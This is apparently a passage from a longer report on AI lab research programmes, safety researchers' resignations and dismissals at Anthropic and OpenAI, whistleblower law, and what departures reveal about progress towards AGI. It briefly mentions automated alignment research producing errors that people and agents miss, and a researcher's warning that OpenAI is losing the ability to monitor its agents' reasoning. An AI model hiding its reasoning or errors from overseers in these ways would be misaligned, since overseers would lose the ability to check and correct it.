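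The people were also at a disadvantage. Each had up to eight hours to write down one idea and couldn't test or improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

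The hardest part of the 2023 plan remains untested. OpenAI wanted an automated researcher for problems that people can't judge reliably, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such measure, so automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab might then be wrongly confident that it had aligned a system.

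The programme has therefore moved to Anthropic and made progress there, but it hasn't met its original goal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

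### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, as Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* also reports. Sutskever, who already directed the research, took over as chief executive within days.

In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced an investment in SSI, along with access to new chips that the two companies said would increase SSI's computing capacity tenfold. They described the sum only as "substantial", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. The total appears to include the $5 billion estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate.

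Outsiders know almost nothing about SSI's research. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that SSI published no research in its first two years and that its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Sutskever has said the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", but that description doesn't show what SSI has tried or whether it worked.

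In August 2026, SSI was rumoured to be about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, had said on a podcast that a release was planned for that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested, posted that he had access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but didn't name the model. Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning after training by updating its own weights as it read. If so, it would address the weakness in long-term memory for which GPT-5 lost many points on the ten-ability definition of AGI.

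No release appears to have followed by early December. A delay of a few months is weak evidence of trouble, since companies often miss such dates and SSI hadn't announced this one. The rumours were also weak evidence of a breakthrough, because they came largely from people with money in the company or from people who couldn't confirm which model they meant.

If SSI sells an ordinary language model first, it will have given up its planned "straight shot" to safe superintelligence. Readers could then ask whether it has changed its research question too.

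### Meta and xAI

Yann LeCun founded Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory in 2013. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave to start a company and continue his research on "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. The company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026, so he is now pursuing the same research question outside Meta with new funding.

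Meta's language models were a separate programme, which LeCun didn't lead. The company released Llama 4 in April 2025 and replaced it a year later with Muse Spark, the first model it released under Alexandr Wang. Meta may have changed the name because it started again with new methods, or only because it wanted a new brand after Llama 4's poor reception. An outsider would need to compare the two models' designs, training data and staff to tell which.

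Meta has also lost recent hires. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined in October 2025 and left within a year. Unless we know what he was leading, we can't tell whether his exit harmed a programme or just ended a job that didn't suit him.

Musk founded xAI with 11 other people. Half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, and the press reported in late March that the last of Musk's co-founders had left too. xAI still released Grok 4.6 that August. Musk had kept the chips, money and authority to continue, and he could hire other engineers.

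New versions of Grok are not evidence that the founders' own research continued. Christian Szegedy, for example, who was known for work on AI that reasons about mathematics, left xAI in February 2025 and later founded Math, Inc., which uses AI to write formal proofs. Tracing what became of his work requires looking at Math, Inc. as well as Grok.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

People who leave a lab are useful witnesses because they may have seen models and records that no outsider has. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. (Nolan dates the post to Monday the 7th, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers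 of AI development* (2026) dates it to the Tuesday.)

His account of what staff believe is well supported by two current Anthropic employees, who have something to lose by confirming a criticism of their employer. Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

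The belief may still be wrong, and it isn't new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Coxon's post is therefore better evidence of how worried the staff are than of how close Anthropic is to superintelligence.

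In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon says he hasn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which is more favourable to the company than the headline suggests. He fears that Anthropic will compromise safety in the future because, in his view, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This is a forecast by someone who knows the company, though he had worked there for only four months.

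He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Giving them up is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong. He still had shares in OpenAI, which could gain from criticism of Anthropic, but he criticised both companies. By November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

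Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million, although he had led the team he was describing. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026. It also cites the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

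### David Robinson and the dismissals at OpenAI

David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in late September 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that he then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. Optimism is hard to measure, so the most useful parts of such an article are any specific decisions it describes, which a reader could compare with OpenAI's published incident reports.

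About a week later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. They published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

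Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denies leaking it. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In its statement, the company says an investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but doesn't say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full.

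The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher could break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against someone whose criticism it disliked. To find out what happened, an independent investigator would need to see the messages to METR, the rules in force at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. None of that is public, so there is no good reason yet to prefer either account.

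Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and by mid-November Zvi was referring to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI has therefore not abandoned outside assessment, but outsiders can check whether it has pulled back from METR by looking at how much METR can see and publish.

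The dismissals matter for checking milestone claims because outsiders often get evidence from inside a lab through people like Korbak. If his former colleagues now say less to evaluators for fear of losing their jobs, the evaluators' reports will be less complete. The dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI has reached AGI or is far from it.

### What former staff are free to say

A confidentiality agreement usually covers facts that the company hasn't published, such as test scores, designs and plans. A non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even if it is true and already public. A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can generally say "I think the company is reckless" but not "the unreleased model failed this test 40 times". So former staff often give opinions without the details that would let anyone check them.

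Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements containing both kinds of restriction. Kahn reports that the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its exit papers. Friendly farewell messages from that period are weak evidence of what people thought, because some of the writers may have had a lot of money at stake.

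Whistleblower laws override confidentiality agreements in some cases, but usually only for reports to particular people.

| Law | What a person can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
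| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State or federal authorities, and certain people inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

None of the three US laws gives a general right to publish a lab's secrets on X or hand them to a journalist. The EU directive can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. It also covers people who have left the company.

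SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A warning to a manager about a specific danger could count as a protected report, but a conversation with METR probably wouldn't by itself, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

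These laws cover milestone claims poorly. Suppose an engineer knows that a lab rigged the test behind its announcement of AGI. SB 53 might not protect the engineer, because an exaggerated claim is not a catastrophic risk. But if the lab used the claim to sell shares, the engineer could take the evidence to the SEC, and no confidentiality agreement could lawfully prevent that.

### Do departures show how close a lab is to its goal?

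Some people take resignations from AI labs as a sign that AGI is far off, arguing that nobody would leave a lab on the verge of building it. Others conclude from the same resignations that AGI is dangerously close, because they think researchers leave after seeing something frightening.

Either could be true of a particular person, but to draw a conclusion about the lab, we need to know whether resignations are more common at labs close to AGI. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a lab is within a year of AGI, and then a senior researcher resigns. If such a resignation is twice as likely at a lab that close, the chance rises to 33% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8)). If it is half as likely, the chance falls to 11%, and if it is equally likely, the chance stays at 20%. Nobody has measured which of these is right.

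The reasons people give for leaving are often unrelated to how close the lab is to AGI. Leike left over priorities and compute, and Candela wanted to write code again. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" and planned to study poetry. PC Gamer names three others who had recently left Anthropic, and all three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. LeCun thinks language models are far from human-level intelligence, but he had said so for years before he left Meta, so his departure added little to what we knew of his view.

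People with the same inside knowledge can also disagree. Sutskever and Leike led the same team and left OpenAI in the same week. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they reached a breaking point. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reports. A reader who takes Leike's departure as a warning therefore needs a reason not to be reassured by Sutskever's.

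Normal turnover sometimes produces several departures close together, which look significant even though they are a coincidence. Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers and 15% of them leave in a typical year, which is nine a year or 0.75 a month. If they leave at random times, the chance that three or more go in the same month is about 4%. Across five such labs there are 60 chances a year for this to happen, so we should expect two or three such months every year, and those are the months journalists will report on.

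Money also affects when people leave. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and companies often bar staff from selling for up to about six months after a listing. If many people leave Anthropic in mid-2027, the simplest explanation may be that selling shares has given them enough money to leave.

A departure is evidence about a milestone only if it comes with a claim about the lab's systems that somebody else can confirm. If a departing employee says "I'm frightened by what I saw", that could describe almost any strong model. "In August the model designed and trained its own successor without human help" would be far more informative, because an embedded evaluator could look for the records of that training run.
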